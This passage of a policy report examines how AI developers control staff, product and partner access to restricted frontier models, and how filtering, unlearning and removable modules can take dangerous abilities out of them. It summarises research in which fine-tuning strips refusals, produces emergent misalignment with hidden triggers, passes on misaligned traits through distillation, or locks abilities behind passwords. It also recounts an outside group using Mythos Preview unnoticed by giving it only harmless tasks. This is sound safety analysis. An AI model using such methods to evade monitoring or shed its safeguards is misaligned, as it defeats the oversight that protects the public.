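The company could still ask outsiders to run a shorter set of tests on the first version that many employees will use, and then test later versions. That would delay staff access, perhaps by weeks, and would give another group access to the model when it has been tested least. The delay seems easiest to justify for a model that is much more capable than earlier ones. Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview suggests that a company's own tests may no longer be adequate for such a model, and the review that Anthropic required before general staff use was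 internal.

Companies also differed in the testing they required of themselves. In the summer 2025 survey, xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no formal risk-management requirements for broad internal deployment. Zhipu AI had formal requirements, but they were less strict than those for public release. OpenAI pointed to its rules for Critical models and said it had no such models, an answer that became outdated when it rated Astra Critical.

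In the same survey, xAI reported no formal testing requirements but said it logged all inputs and outputs from internal use and kept them for at least 30 days. Such logs help investigators after an incident, but they don't stop an unsuitable model from reaching thousands of employees. Zhipu AI said it kept the same logs, analysed every internal interaction for abnormal activity and monitored outputs live. It selected all five safeguards on the survey's list, including filters against misuse and limits on helpful-only models. On paper, this made Zhipu AI the most careful of the three companies that answered, but the survey did not verify whether the safeguards worked, and the institute gave Z.ai an F for risk assessment in 2026.

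OpenAI's answer had become more detailed by 2026. As in its framework, OpenAI treated internal use of models with High cybersecurity capability as a risk because of what the model itself might do, and it explicitly said that employee misuse was not the reason. It also described a monitoring system that reads the full record of its internal coding agents' work, including their reasoning, and alerts staff to actions that may go against the user's intent or break the company's security rules. OpenAI did not say how long it keeps those records. If it deletes them early, investigators could lack evidence about a problem discovered months later.

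In the November account of OpenAI's three stages, outside testing is still part of public release, not staff use. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published that month, OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would begin assessing its models and safeguards on its premises. Assessors working inside the company could examine a model before most employees receive it, but the three stages do not require OpenAI to wait for their findings.

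## Moving restricted models into products and partner companies

Connecting a model to a product can add millions of users in a day, while opening it to staff adds them gradually. The product also comes with its own data, tools and customers, so the company has to approve the product as well as the model.

### How a product gets a model

Large companies commonly run their models on a central platform. The platform team keeps the weights on its own machines, and product teams send requests to the models over the company's network. To use a particular model, a team asks for an account on the platform. Before the product reaches users, launch reviewers decide what it may do with the model, which tools and data the model may use, and what safeguards are needed.

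According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a forum at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, approves the release of each model. Other reviewers, including central risk experts and forums that specialise in applications, then examine each application built on the model. This account covers launches and does not specify who approves a tool that only Google's staff will use.

Google's Chrome browser illustrates why each application needs its own review. Gemini models can carry out tasks on websites in Chrome, so Google added a separate model that blocks actions the user did not intend, restricted Gemini to data related to its task, and made it ask the user before paying for anything, posting on social media or using a password. A feature that only summarises email needs few of these safeguards, so a reviewer would learn little about Chrome from that feature's approval.

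A useful approval for moving a restricted model into a product specifies the model version, the product, its users, the tools and the safeguards, and it lapses when any of them changes.

### One shared service or several

In Sequoia Capital's interview *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick*, Kilpatrick estimated that Google has between 50 and 100 products and said that everything now uses Gemini in some way. He also said the products increasingly share an agent harness, the software that gives a model tools and runs it through a task. 鲍 writes in *追求“跑分”但“实测”平平，谷歌“新旗舰”Gemini 4被内部员工质疑* that Search, Maps, Gmail and Chrome all depend on Gemini and that each has more than a billion users. None of this shows how Google controls access, since products can share a family of models without sharing accounts or permissions.

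A company can serve a model to its products in several ways:

| | One shared service | A separate service for each product | Shared weights with a separate gateway for each product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the weights | Few | At least one per product | Few |
| Withdrawing a dangerous model | One action stops every product | Every team has to act | The platform can stop one product or all of them |
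| An approval that is too broad | May extend to every product | Usually affects one product | Usually affects one product |
| Tracing one person's requests across products | Easy | Hard | Easy if the company combines the logs |

A gateway here is a checkpoint with its own accounts, filters and usage limits. This arrangement seems the best of the three for a dangerous model because it follows RAND's advice to keep few copies of the weights and still lets the company cut off a single product. Its weakness is that products also call one another.

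Suppose a company approves a flaw-finding model for a scanner that 30 security engineers use on the company's own code. The team behind a code-review assistant connects it to the scanner, reasoning that the scanner is an approved internal tool. The customer-support team later connects its chatbot to the code-review assistant for the same reason. A customer can now paste someone else's code into the chat and receive a list of its weaknesses. Nobody approved this use, although each team relied on something that reviewers had approved, which makes this another confused deputy problem, this time involving three teams.

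Reviewing every connection between products by hand is impractical, since 50 products can have 2,450 direct connections (50 × 49), plus longer chains. The platform can instead pass the original user's identity with each request, so that the model service can check both the user's and the product's permissions and refuse a customer who lacks access.

An approval can also stay in effect after the model it was meant for has been replaced. If a product requests the "latest" model from the platform, it receives a stronger one as soon as the platform team changes what that name refers to. Naming an exact version in the approval prevents this, but it also delays any safety improvements in the new version.

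### The Bing test in India

Product teams often try a change on a small share of users before launching it. A launch review can miss such a trial if the team doesn't think of it as a launch. Yet if a service has 100 million daily users, a trial on 0.1% of them reaches 100,000 people.

Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in Bing seems to have been a case of this kind. The company's joint safety board with OpenAI was supposed to review such a model before its first release. In June 2024, well before the New Yorker investigation described earlier, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested the model in India in 2022 without the board's approval. He said the board found out through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop a wider release. Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him.

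Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, first told the newspaper that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, Microsoft corrected this and said that Bing had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. It also acknowledged that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, though it said approval came later. The correction is the best evidence in the case, because Microsoft had an interest in standing by its denial. It doesn't show how many people the test reached, or whether Microsoft went ahead against OpenAI's advice.

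Reports of strange behaviour are weaker evidence of which model a product uses. In November 2022 a user complained on Microsoft's support forum about a rude Bing chatbot called Sidney. The complaint doesn't show which model produced the rude answers, because Microsoft has said that it began testing a chat feature code-named Sydney in India in late 2020, using older models.

OpenAI's directors learned of the test by chance. The journalist Keach Hagey reports in *The Optimist*, her 2025 biography of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that an employee stopped a director in a hallway after a board meeting and mentioned it. Nobody had told the independent directors that Microsoft had skipped the safety approval.

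Hagey also describes a dispute over three planned enhancements to GPT-4 in the winter of 2022. Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved all three. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one. According to the New Yorker, the unapproved features included one that let users fine-tune the model and another that made it a personal assistant. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, and an assistant may need access to its user's accounts, so approval of some other feature could not reasonably cover these two.

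Toner later voted to remove Altman, so she is not a neutral witness, but her claim is fairly specific and could be checked against the safety board's records. If she is right, the review process had produced the correct answer, but the directors could not rely on what management told them about it. Giving the directors the approval records themselves would have fixed that.

Neither company appears to have announced a new rule for product tests in response. Microsoft's researchers still published WizardLM 2 without running a required test in April 2024. A technical block would be more reliable than a rule that each team has to remember. The platform could withhold an unreleased model's answers from anyone outside the company unless an approval had been recorded, however small the test.

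### Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon

In autumn 2026, Google twice gave cybersecurity defenders access to a new model before the public. On 30 September it announced Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model, and initially released it only to vetted cybersecurity experts, according to eNCA's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google also voluntarily gave the US government early access and said it would gather testers' feedback before a wider release.

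The restriction lasted 13 days. On 13 October, Google opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Google handled Gemini 4 Carbon in much the same way, introducing it to selected defenders in late October. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced its general release on 10 November.

Carbon reached Google's products under different conditions. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* that subscribers to AI Ultra, which starts at $100 a month in the US, could use it in the Gemini app, Search's AI Mode and the coding platform Antigravity. In Search, they also had to be adults in a supported country with a personal Google account, and they had a daily usage limit. Developers and businesses could use Carbon through separate paid services. Some of these conditions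 probably have more to do with cost than danger, because Carbon uses more computation than Argon to explore a problem and check its work.

The head start had some value. Google said early testers used Argon to find a flaw, missed by other advanced models, that exposed sensitive personal information in software used by hospitals around the world. But finding a flaw in two weeks is much easier than getting every hospital to install the repair. One example from the developer is also weak evidence of how many flaws defenders fixed before Argon became public.

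Google withheld Argon from the public but let some of its staff use it. 鲍 relays a Bloomberg report that some people inside Google with direct access doubted the model's coding ability. Google called such claims inaccurate, and another employee told Bloomberg that people inside the company broadly agreed the model was at the frontier. The disagreement suggests that employees in more than one role had tried Argon or seen its results.

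Google does not appear to have disclosed which teams could use Argon, whether their members had to show a need for it, or which products ran on it before 13 October. The wide use of Gemini doesn't show where Argon was used, because a product such as Gmail could depend on Gemini but run on an older or smaller model. It is also unclear whether employees had the same safeguards as the public or the freer access that Google gave to defenders.

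### Removing the filters or building a separate model

*Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Google gave trusted defenders a version of Argon without its cyber safeguards. Google also said that Argon was designed to refuse requests that could aid cyberattacks. Both statements can be true if Google applies different safeguards to different customers.

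Google had already used a separate model for similar work. On 2 September it launched the Fairwind Program, which gives governments and other trusted organisations early access to its cyber-defence tools. The program's first model was Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, which works with CodeMender, an agent that finds and repairs flaws (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). Google reserved this model for a smaller group and let other Google Cloud customers use CodeMender only with publicly available models. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes Fairwind in its section on trusted access.

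OpenAI has a separate cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, alongside the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra. It introduced an earlier model in the same line, GPT-5.4-Cyber, in April 2026. The company said it had trained that model to refuse fewer legitimate security requests, and offered it to vetted defenders. It also warned that it might limit access through other companies' platforms, where it could see less about who was using the model and why. OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed which of its own teams may use GPT-6 Cyber.

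If the restriction is a setting on a customer's account, one wrong setting can give an ordinary customer unguarded access. A separate model has its own name, so the platform can block it for every account that isn't on an approved list, which makes errors easier to prevent and spot. But the company then has to protect another set of weights and test another model, and it must still check whether the general-purpose model has the same dangerous abilities.

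With either approach, the company still has to decide which employees may use the model. A product manager might need to see a demonstration of GPT-6 Cyber without needing an account that can send it any request. The company could let the manager watch a security engineer use the model, or provide a finished tool that accepts only code from an approved project.

### When a partner chooses the users

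A developer that lends a model to another organisation also hands over part of the decision about who may use it. Fairwind had more than 650 partners at its launch. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* sets out what they have to accept:

- Google checks each organisation's security history and record of ethical operations.
- Only internal teams for cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses, may use the cyber model.
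- Each person signs in individually, using a method that resists phishing, and the partner tracks employees' access and use.
- Partners may use the model for tasks such as malware analysis, but only for defence or academic research.
- Partners may not share, redistribute or sell access.

These terms limit access by type of work and require a record of each user, which makes them closer to a need-to-know rule than anything Google is known to have published for its own employees. The public evidence doesn't show whether a security analyst at a partner company has to meet stricter conditions than a Google engineer on an unrelated team, though it would be odd if that were the case.

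The terms also leave a gap, because Google says it checks the organisation but the partner selects the individuals. If 650 partners each admitted ten people, 6,500 outsiders could use the model. At the illustrative 0.1% risk used earlier, the group would almost certainly include a bad actor. These users can't simply copy the weights, but a developer should still expect some misuse and design its monitoring to catch it.

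Multi-product companies can receive restricted models from other developers as well as build their own. Anthropic's first partners for Mythos Preview, in April 2026, included Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three employ many security specialists, but they also have teams with no need for an exceptionally capable hacking model. They don't appear to have disclosed which employees received access. They also offered the model to approved customers through their cloud platforms, so their systems had to keep a rival's restricted model separate from the public models they sold.

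### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview failed at a contractor. On 21 April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using the model since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced its limited release. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had permission to see some of Anthropic's models. The group guessed the model's online address from the format Anthropic had used for other models.

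Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through one of its suppliers' computer systems, and that it had no evidence the access had gone beyond that supplier's systems or affected its own. This confirmed the investigation but not every detail of Bloomberg's account. However, the group had shown Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which are much stronger evidence than an anonymous claim.

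Anthropic had chosen which organisations should receive Mythos Preview, but this did not stop someone who came in through the supplier. If Bloomberg's account is right, the contractor's existing permission extended to a model that the contractor had no approval to use. Knowing or guessing an address should never be enough to gain access. Saltzer and Schroeder made a similar point in 1975, arguing that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. The service should have refused any account not on the list for Mythos Preview, even one that could use every earlier model.

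Bloomberg reported that the group avoided hacking requests and gave the model harmless tasks, such as building simple websites, so that Anthropic would not notice. A cyberattack filter would not flag those requests. Monitoring should therefore also check whether each user is entitled to use the model, and raise an alert when a contractor's account starts using a new model. Fairwind's requirement for individual sign-in would help investigators identify an account holder who shared access, but would not prevent the sharing. Stolen or exposed keys, such as those that leaked from xAI, pose the same problem.

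The incident became public because the group talked to a journalist about two weeks after it began using the model. Anthropic may have already noticed the group's use, but in its statement it said it was investigating a report and did not mention detecting the use itself. The company does not appear to have published the results of its investigation or said what it changed at the supplier. The group's apparent restraint limited the harm, but a criminal group with the same access could have spent those two weeks looking for flaws to exploit.

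## Fine-tunes, distilled models and versions with a capability removed

A list of people who may use Mythos Preview covers only that model. Teams in a large company often change a model before using it. They may fine-tune it on their own documents or distill it, which means training a smaller, cheaper model on its outputs so that some of its abilities carry over. The new model gets a new name, so if the access system checks only names, the new model may start with no restrictions even though it can do much of what the restricted one could.

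The new model can also behave worse than the old one. It may keep a dangerous ability but stop refusing requests to use it, or it may learn a behavior that nobody intended.

### What further training can change

Fine-tuning can easily weaken a model's refusals. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its public interface on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, and it then complied with nearly any harmful request. Popular training sets with nothing harmful in them also weakened its refusals, though by less, so a product team could weaken a model's refusals by accident. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, but Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) review later studies in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* and conclude that a few hundred steps of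 deliberate fine-tuning can undo safeguards added after a model's main training, using negligible computing power.

Training a model on a narrow task can also make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as recommending that AI enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

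In a control experiment, the training examples contained the same flawed code, but the user had requested it for a security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned, so the flawed code alone was not the cause. The researchers also trained a version that misbehaved only when a trigger appeared in the request. It would pass ordinary tests, which would not include the trigger.

A security team could plausibly run into this problem if it trained a model on vulnerable code to find flaws. The control suggests that the team should make the legitimate purpose clear in every example. Repair may take little work, since OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that a few hundred harmless examples could restore good behaviour. But someone has to notice the problem first, and a team that builds coding tools has little reason to test how its model answers questions unrelated to code.

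Distillation can pass on traits that aren't visible in the training data. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a number and trained a "student" copy of the same base model on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. They repeated the experiment with a misaligned teacher and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The new student gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of the test questions, compared with less than 1% for control models.

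The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. A proof in the paper helps explain why. If two models start from the same weights, training the student a small step towards imitating the teacher, on any inputs, does not move it away from the teacher overall and usually moves it closer. A company that distils one of its models into another from the same family therefore can't rely on reading the training data to tell what the student will learn. But the experiments mostly concerned preferences and conduct, and don't show that a language model can learn to hack from lists of numbers.

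A distilled model probably learns dangerous skills more easily from outputs that demonstrate them. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model into its own Kimi K3. K3 did well on general tests but poorly on hacking. In British and American government tests published by NIST, the US standards agency, it reached step 17 on average in a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. The Decoder suggests that distillation might explain K3's uneven results. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced attacks, so a training set made from Fable's answers would contain few examples of them. This explanation is plausible but depends on an unproven accusation. If it is right, an internal team that distils a helpful-only model runs a greater risk of passing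 on dangerous skills, because no filter has removed the dangerous answers.

### The exposed xAI keys

Two incidents at xAI show how many derived models can accumulate behind one account. Programs usually identify themselves to a model service with an API key, a secret string that works like a password. An xAI technical employee published one on GitHub, a code-sharing site. GitGuardian, a company that searches for exposed keys, warned the employee on 2 March 2025. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that the key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. The repository containing the key disappeared within hours. The report does not give the date the exposure began or the date xAI cancelled the key, so the key was exposed for at least 59 days.

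The key gave access to at least 60 fine-tuned and private models. They included an unreleased version of Grok, a model named "tweet-rejector" and another named "grok-spacex-2024-11-04". Eric Fourrier of GitGuardian said xAI appeared to have fine-tuned some of them on data from SpaceX and others on data from Tesla, both of which Elon Musk also runs. xAI did not respond to a request for comment.

On 13 July, Marko Elez published another xAI key on GitHub. He worked for the Department of Government Efficiency, a US government body that Musk had led. KrebsOnSecurity reported that the key gave access to at least 52 models, including one that was four days old, and that it still worked after Elez's file was removed. The July article does not say that these models were private or tuned for other companies. It also calls the first leaker a government employee, which conflicts with the more detailed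 May report.

Neither report describes any misuse. GitGuardian said the first key carried the identity of its user, which suggests that one employee's account could reach all 60 models. This person probably did not have a current task for each of them. A need-to-know rule would have made the key far less useful to whoever found it, though it would not have kept the key off GitHub.

### A lineage register and an inheritance rule

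To restrict derived models, a company first has to know which ones exist. A lineage register could record, for each model:

- the base model it started from, and every model whose outputs went into its training
- any restricted data used in training
- its owner, and the products and machines that run it
- its access tier, the tests behind that tier and the person who approved it

Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose whether their internal models are fine-tuned or distilled variants of public ones. Disclosure would help outsiders trace abilities and behaviour from one generation to the next, and judge what safety training an internal model probably received. They suggest telling auditors and regulators first and the public after a short delay, because a model's origins can reveal research plans.

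No large developer appears to have published an internal rule for derived models, so the following one is an illustration. A derived model takes the strictest tier among its parents until tests justify a lower one. If higher numbers mean stricter tiers, then

T(new model) = max(T(parent 1), T(parent 2), ..., T(parent n)).

A model counts as a parent if the new model started from its weights or trained on its outputs. If the company also uses compartments, the new model inherits all of its parents' compartments, as labels do under Bell–LaPadula. The formula sets a minimum, since a fine-tune that no longer refuses harmful requests may need a stricter tier than any of its parents.

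Suppose a company has three tiers of access to its AI models (all numbers in this example are invented). Any employee or product may use a tier 1 model, only approved teams may use a tier 2 model, and only named people with a current task may use a tier 3 model. One of the tier 3 models is very good at exploiting software flaws. The coding team trains an ordinary small tier 1 model on 200,000 of the tier 3 model's answers to programming questions. The customer-service team then fine-tunes the resulting coding model on old customer conversations. Testers give every model the same 100 hacking tasks, then briefly retrain each one on security examples and repeat the test.

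| Model | Parents | Starting tier | Tasks solved as supplied | Tasks solved after retraining | Tier after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted model | None | 3 | 80 | 82 | 3 |
| Coding model | Ordinary small model (tier 1) and restricted model (tier 3) | 3 | 46 | 50 | 2 |
| Customer-service model | Coding model (tier 3 at the time) | 3 | 11 | 44 | 1 through the support chat, 2 for fine-tuning or copying |

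The customer-service model starts at tier 3 even though nobody on that team has used the restricted model. Fine-tuning hid most of its hacking skill instead of removing it, so the model looks harmless on the first score but not on the second. The reviewers open the support chat to everyone, because customers who can only type into it can't retrain the model. They keep permission to fine-tune the model at tier 2, because an employee with that permission could bring the skill back. They should also test for refusals and for bad behaviour on unrelated subjects, since a hacking score would reveal neither kind of damage.

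If the company discovers that a parent model is more dangerous than it thought, it can also use the register to find, within minutes, all the descendants it needs to recheck. If a model has five direct descendants, each of those has five, and each of those has five more, the company has 155 models to recheck (5 + 25 + 125).

The rule's main weakness is that it can restrict too much. If a company uses its strongest model to write training data for all the others, every model inherits the top tier, and staff will come to see the review as a formality. An exemption for small amounts of data would help, but faster tests seem a better answer because the limit is hard to set. Ten examples were enough to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.

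Employees might also leave a parent out of the register, most likely because they forgot that some of their data came from a restricted model. The company could refuse to start any training job without a list of its sources, and search the training data for text that matches the restricted model's logged answers. Neither check would catch someone who rewrote the answers before training on them.

### Filtering the training data

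A company could avoid many of these decisions by giving most teams a version that lacks the dangerous ability. This differs from GPT-6 Cyber, which is a less restricted model for approved users.

The most direct method is to filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining on 300 million tokens (word fragments), more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after training. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such retraining run would take about ten hours on a single advanced chip and cost only about $50, if the attacker already had suitable data.

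Maiwald and colleagues ran a similar test on models that predict the properties of proteins. They trained models of five sizes, some without viral proteins, and compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered models but only 0.071 in the filtered ones. For other proteins, both rose by about 0.23. Filtering therefore removed a larger share of the dangerous skill as models grew, with little effect on predictions for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing viral proteins restored the lost performance for about $80 at most, even in the largest models. The cost increased with model size and would presumably be much higher for a frontier model.

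Filtering therefore protects well against employees who can only send requests to the model, but poorly against those who can fine-tune it. Many researchers could spend $80 on computing time without anyone asking why, so a company that gives its staff a filtered model should also restrict who may train it and on what data.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried filtering on a much larger model in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company described Kimi K3.1 Pro as its most capable open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so Moonshot couldn't rely on filters or account checks after release.

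*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had risen steadily during the later stages of training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning, then removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of the attacker's choice.

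The released version of Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks within three attempts. A version trained without the filtering solved 90.5%, and the older Kimi K3 solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Filtering doubled the share of failed tasks, from 9.5% to 19%. But it removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3 (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points), so the released model was still much better at hacking than K3.

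Moonshot said it wanted to keep freely available models from extending the limits of hacking ability. It said K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Constantin adds that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7% on the same test. The filtering achieved Moonshot's modest aim, but a company that wanted a version safe for every employee would need a much bigger drop in hacking ability.

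The effect was probably small because exploiting software takes the same skills as writing and debugging it. A developer can remove virology from a general assistant without making it much worse at most jobs, but removing everything useful for hacking would ruin a coding assistant. The test also produced a stronger version of the model, which Moonshot would have to guard if the company kept it. Moonshot does not appear to have disclosed whether it kept that version or which staff may use it.

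### Unlearning

Filtering requires a company to retrain a model, which is very expensive at frontier scale. Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a finished model instead. In one common method, RMU, further training scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes dangerous text and leaves it unchanged for ordinary text.

In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared nine unlearning methods on three recent open-weight models. They measured dangerous biological knowledge with a multiple-choice test on which guessing would score 25%. On Alibaba's Qwen3.5, one method, RMU, lowered the score from 83.2% to 44.1% and left general knowledge intact. Another, gradient ascent, lowered it to 25% but ruined the model, whose score on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, fell from 82.4% to 28.1%.

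The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, from which they had removed the life-science material. The RMU model's score rose back to 78.3%, even though nobody was trying to restore the knowledge. A product team that fine-tunes an unlearned model for customer service might undo the unlearning in the same way, so the inheritance rule should require a new test after every fine-tune, even if the parent model passed.

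### Putting a capability in a removable part

A newer approach lets the model learn the dangerous material but confines that knowledge to weights the company can remove. Training normally adjusts all of a model's weights a little after each batch of text. With gradient routing, introduced in 2024, text on a chosen subject adjusts mainly one designated group of weights. The company can later delete that group or leave it in place for approved users.

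Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) improved the method in *Beyond Data Filtering* and tested it by removing knowledge of biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia. When some of the training text was mislabeled, their version gave a better balance between what the model forgot and what it kept than either filtering or an earlier form of gradient routing. This matters because a company can't label trillions of words without mistakes.

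In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once with a method called GRAM. They added four small modules to each layer of a model, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. When the model trained on virology text, it made predictions with both its general weights and its virology module. Training updated the module every time but the general weights only about half the time, so most of the new knowledge ended up in the module. A company can switch each module on or off, so one training run produces 16 versions of the model (2⁴).

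In a test on models with 800 million parameters, GRAM closely matched separately filtered models. It produced five versions from one training run, while filtering needed five runs. The researchers then hid the subject labels on half of the training data. They scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same performance. On the subjects the models were meant to lack, the filtered models scored 0.85 and GRAM scored 0.60. Filtering treated the unlabelled dangerous text as ordinary text, so the filtered models learned from it. GRAM's modules absorbed much of that text even without labels.

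GRAM's resistance to retraining is less certain. It held up about as well as filtering when the researchers retrained models on about 0.5 million tokens, but the attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 600 times as many. Roland and colleagues say a better-equipped attacker should expect to recover some of the ability. The gap between versions with and without a module widened as models grew to 5 billion parameters, but Roland and colleagues note that larger models without a module were still better than smaller ones at the subject it covered.

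Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and isn't sure it ever will. The experiments measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could carry out an attack. Some dangerous skills may also be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

GRAM has to be part of a model's training from the beginning. Jin and colleagues' method, REX, works on finished models made of many small "experts", where a router selects a few for each token. REX compares how often the router selects each expert for dangerous text and for ordinary text, then copies the experts with the largest difference. It trains the copies on the dangerous text and trains the original experts to work without the copies. The company can then remove the copies and apply a light round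 of unlearning to what remains.

On Qwen3.5, cutting out the copies lowered the biology score from 80.8% to 32.4%. With the same 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning that had undone RMU, the score was 42.8% when the researchers fine-tuned the complete model and then cut out the copies, but 63% when they cut out the copies first. Results also varied between models, and on Intern-S2 the score reached 55% even when they cut out the copies after fine-tuning.

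If a company's platform team gives product teams a model with dangerous knowledge removed and lets them fine-tune it, much of that knowledge may return. It would be safer for the platform team to fine-tune the complete model on a product team's data, then remove the dangerous knowledge and deliver the result. The product team would never need access to the complete model.

### Locks inside the model

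A company could also train a model to show a dangerous ability only when a request contains a password. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* to study whether testers can detect hidden abilities. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the ability without the password. An employee could also share the password, as the xAI employee exposed a key.

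A removable module restricts access better because the platform's ordinary access system can control it. The service checks who is making the request and loads the cybersecurity module only for approved users. Someone who tricks the model into ignoring its instructions still can't use weights that the service hasn't loaded. The platform does have to check authorization correctly, including when another program makes the request on a user's behalf.

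The table compares the methods. Its scores come from different tests and models, so only those for unlearning and REX are directly comparable.

| Method | Cost to the company | Useful ability lost | Resistance to retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | A full training run for each version | Little outside the filtered subject | Withstood up to 300 million tokens, but an attacker could undo it for under $100 on a small model |
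| Unlearning (RMU) | Some extra training of a finished model | Almost none on Qwen3.5, though other unlearning methods ruined the model | Poor: the score rose from 44.1% to 78.3% after ordinary fine-tuning |
| GRAM | One training run for all versions, with slightly larger models | Little, in models of up to 5 billion parameters | Similar to filtering against 0.5 million tokens |
| REX | Several rounds of extra training of a finished model | 3.5 points on MMLU after fine-tuning, mostly in biology and health | The score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, or to 63% if the fine-tuning came after the removal |
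| Password lock | Some extra training of a finished model | None for users with the password | Poor: a few demonstrations can be enough |

Removing a capability would affect some staff more than others. In the REX experiments, ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of the MMLU questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop in score. If a company gave everyone the trimmed model, its advertising team would hardly be inconvenienced, but a team that builds tools for hospitals would lose access to useful knowledge. Those employees would have good reasons to ask for the full version, so the company would still need a way to decide who gets it.

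Removal therefore looks most promising for biology, where most products can do without the dangerous knowledge. The evidence for hacking is harder to interpret. REX reduced Qwen3.5's score on a cybersecurity quiz to 28.2%, close to guessing, while its MMLU score fell by less than two points. But the quiz tested only knowledge of attacks, and in Moonshot's test, which required working attacks, the filtered Kimi model still produced them in four cases out of five.

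## Legal duties and outside checks on internal access

Companies have privately made nearly all the access decisions described so far. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require the largest developers to assess and report on the dangers of using their own models, though mostly in confidence. None of these laws limits how many employees may use a model, so their effect on staff access depends on what companies promise in their own plans and whether anyone checks that they keep those promises.

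### What the laws require in December 2026

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has nearly the same text but takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks and incident reporting. That law takes effect in 2027. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules a year later. A Code of Practice explains how developers can comply, but it binds only the companies that signed it.

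| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force? | Yes | From 1 January 2027 | Yes, though lawyers dispute whether it covers purely internal models |
| Trigger | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | The same, for models with a link to New York | A general-purpose model with "systemic risk" |
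| Duty on internal use | Publish a framework that covers internal use, and summarise the risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule | The same, plus registration | Assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life |
| Who sees the reports | The public sees the framework, with redactions. The state's Office of Emergency Services gets the summaries | The public sees the framework, with redactions. A new state AI office gets the summaries | The EU's AI Office |
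| Staff and insiders | The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders | The same | Signatories must guard against insider threats |
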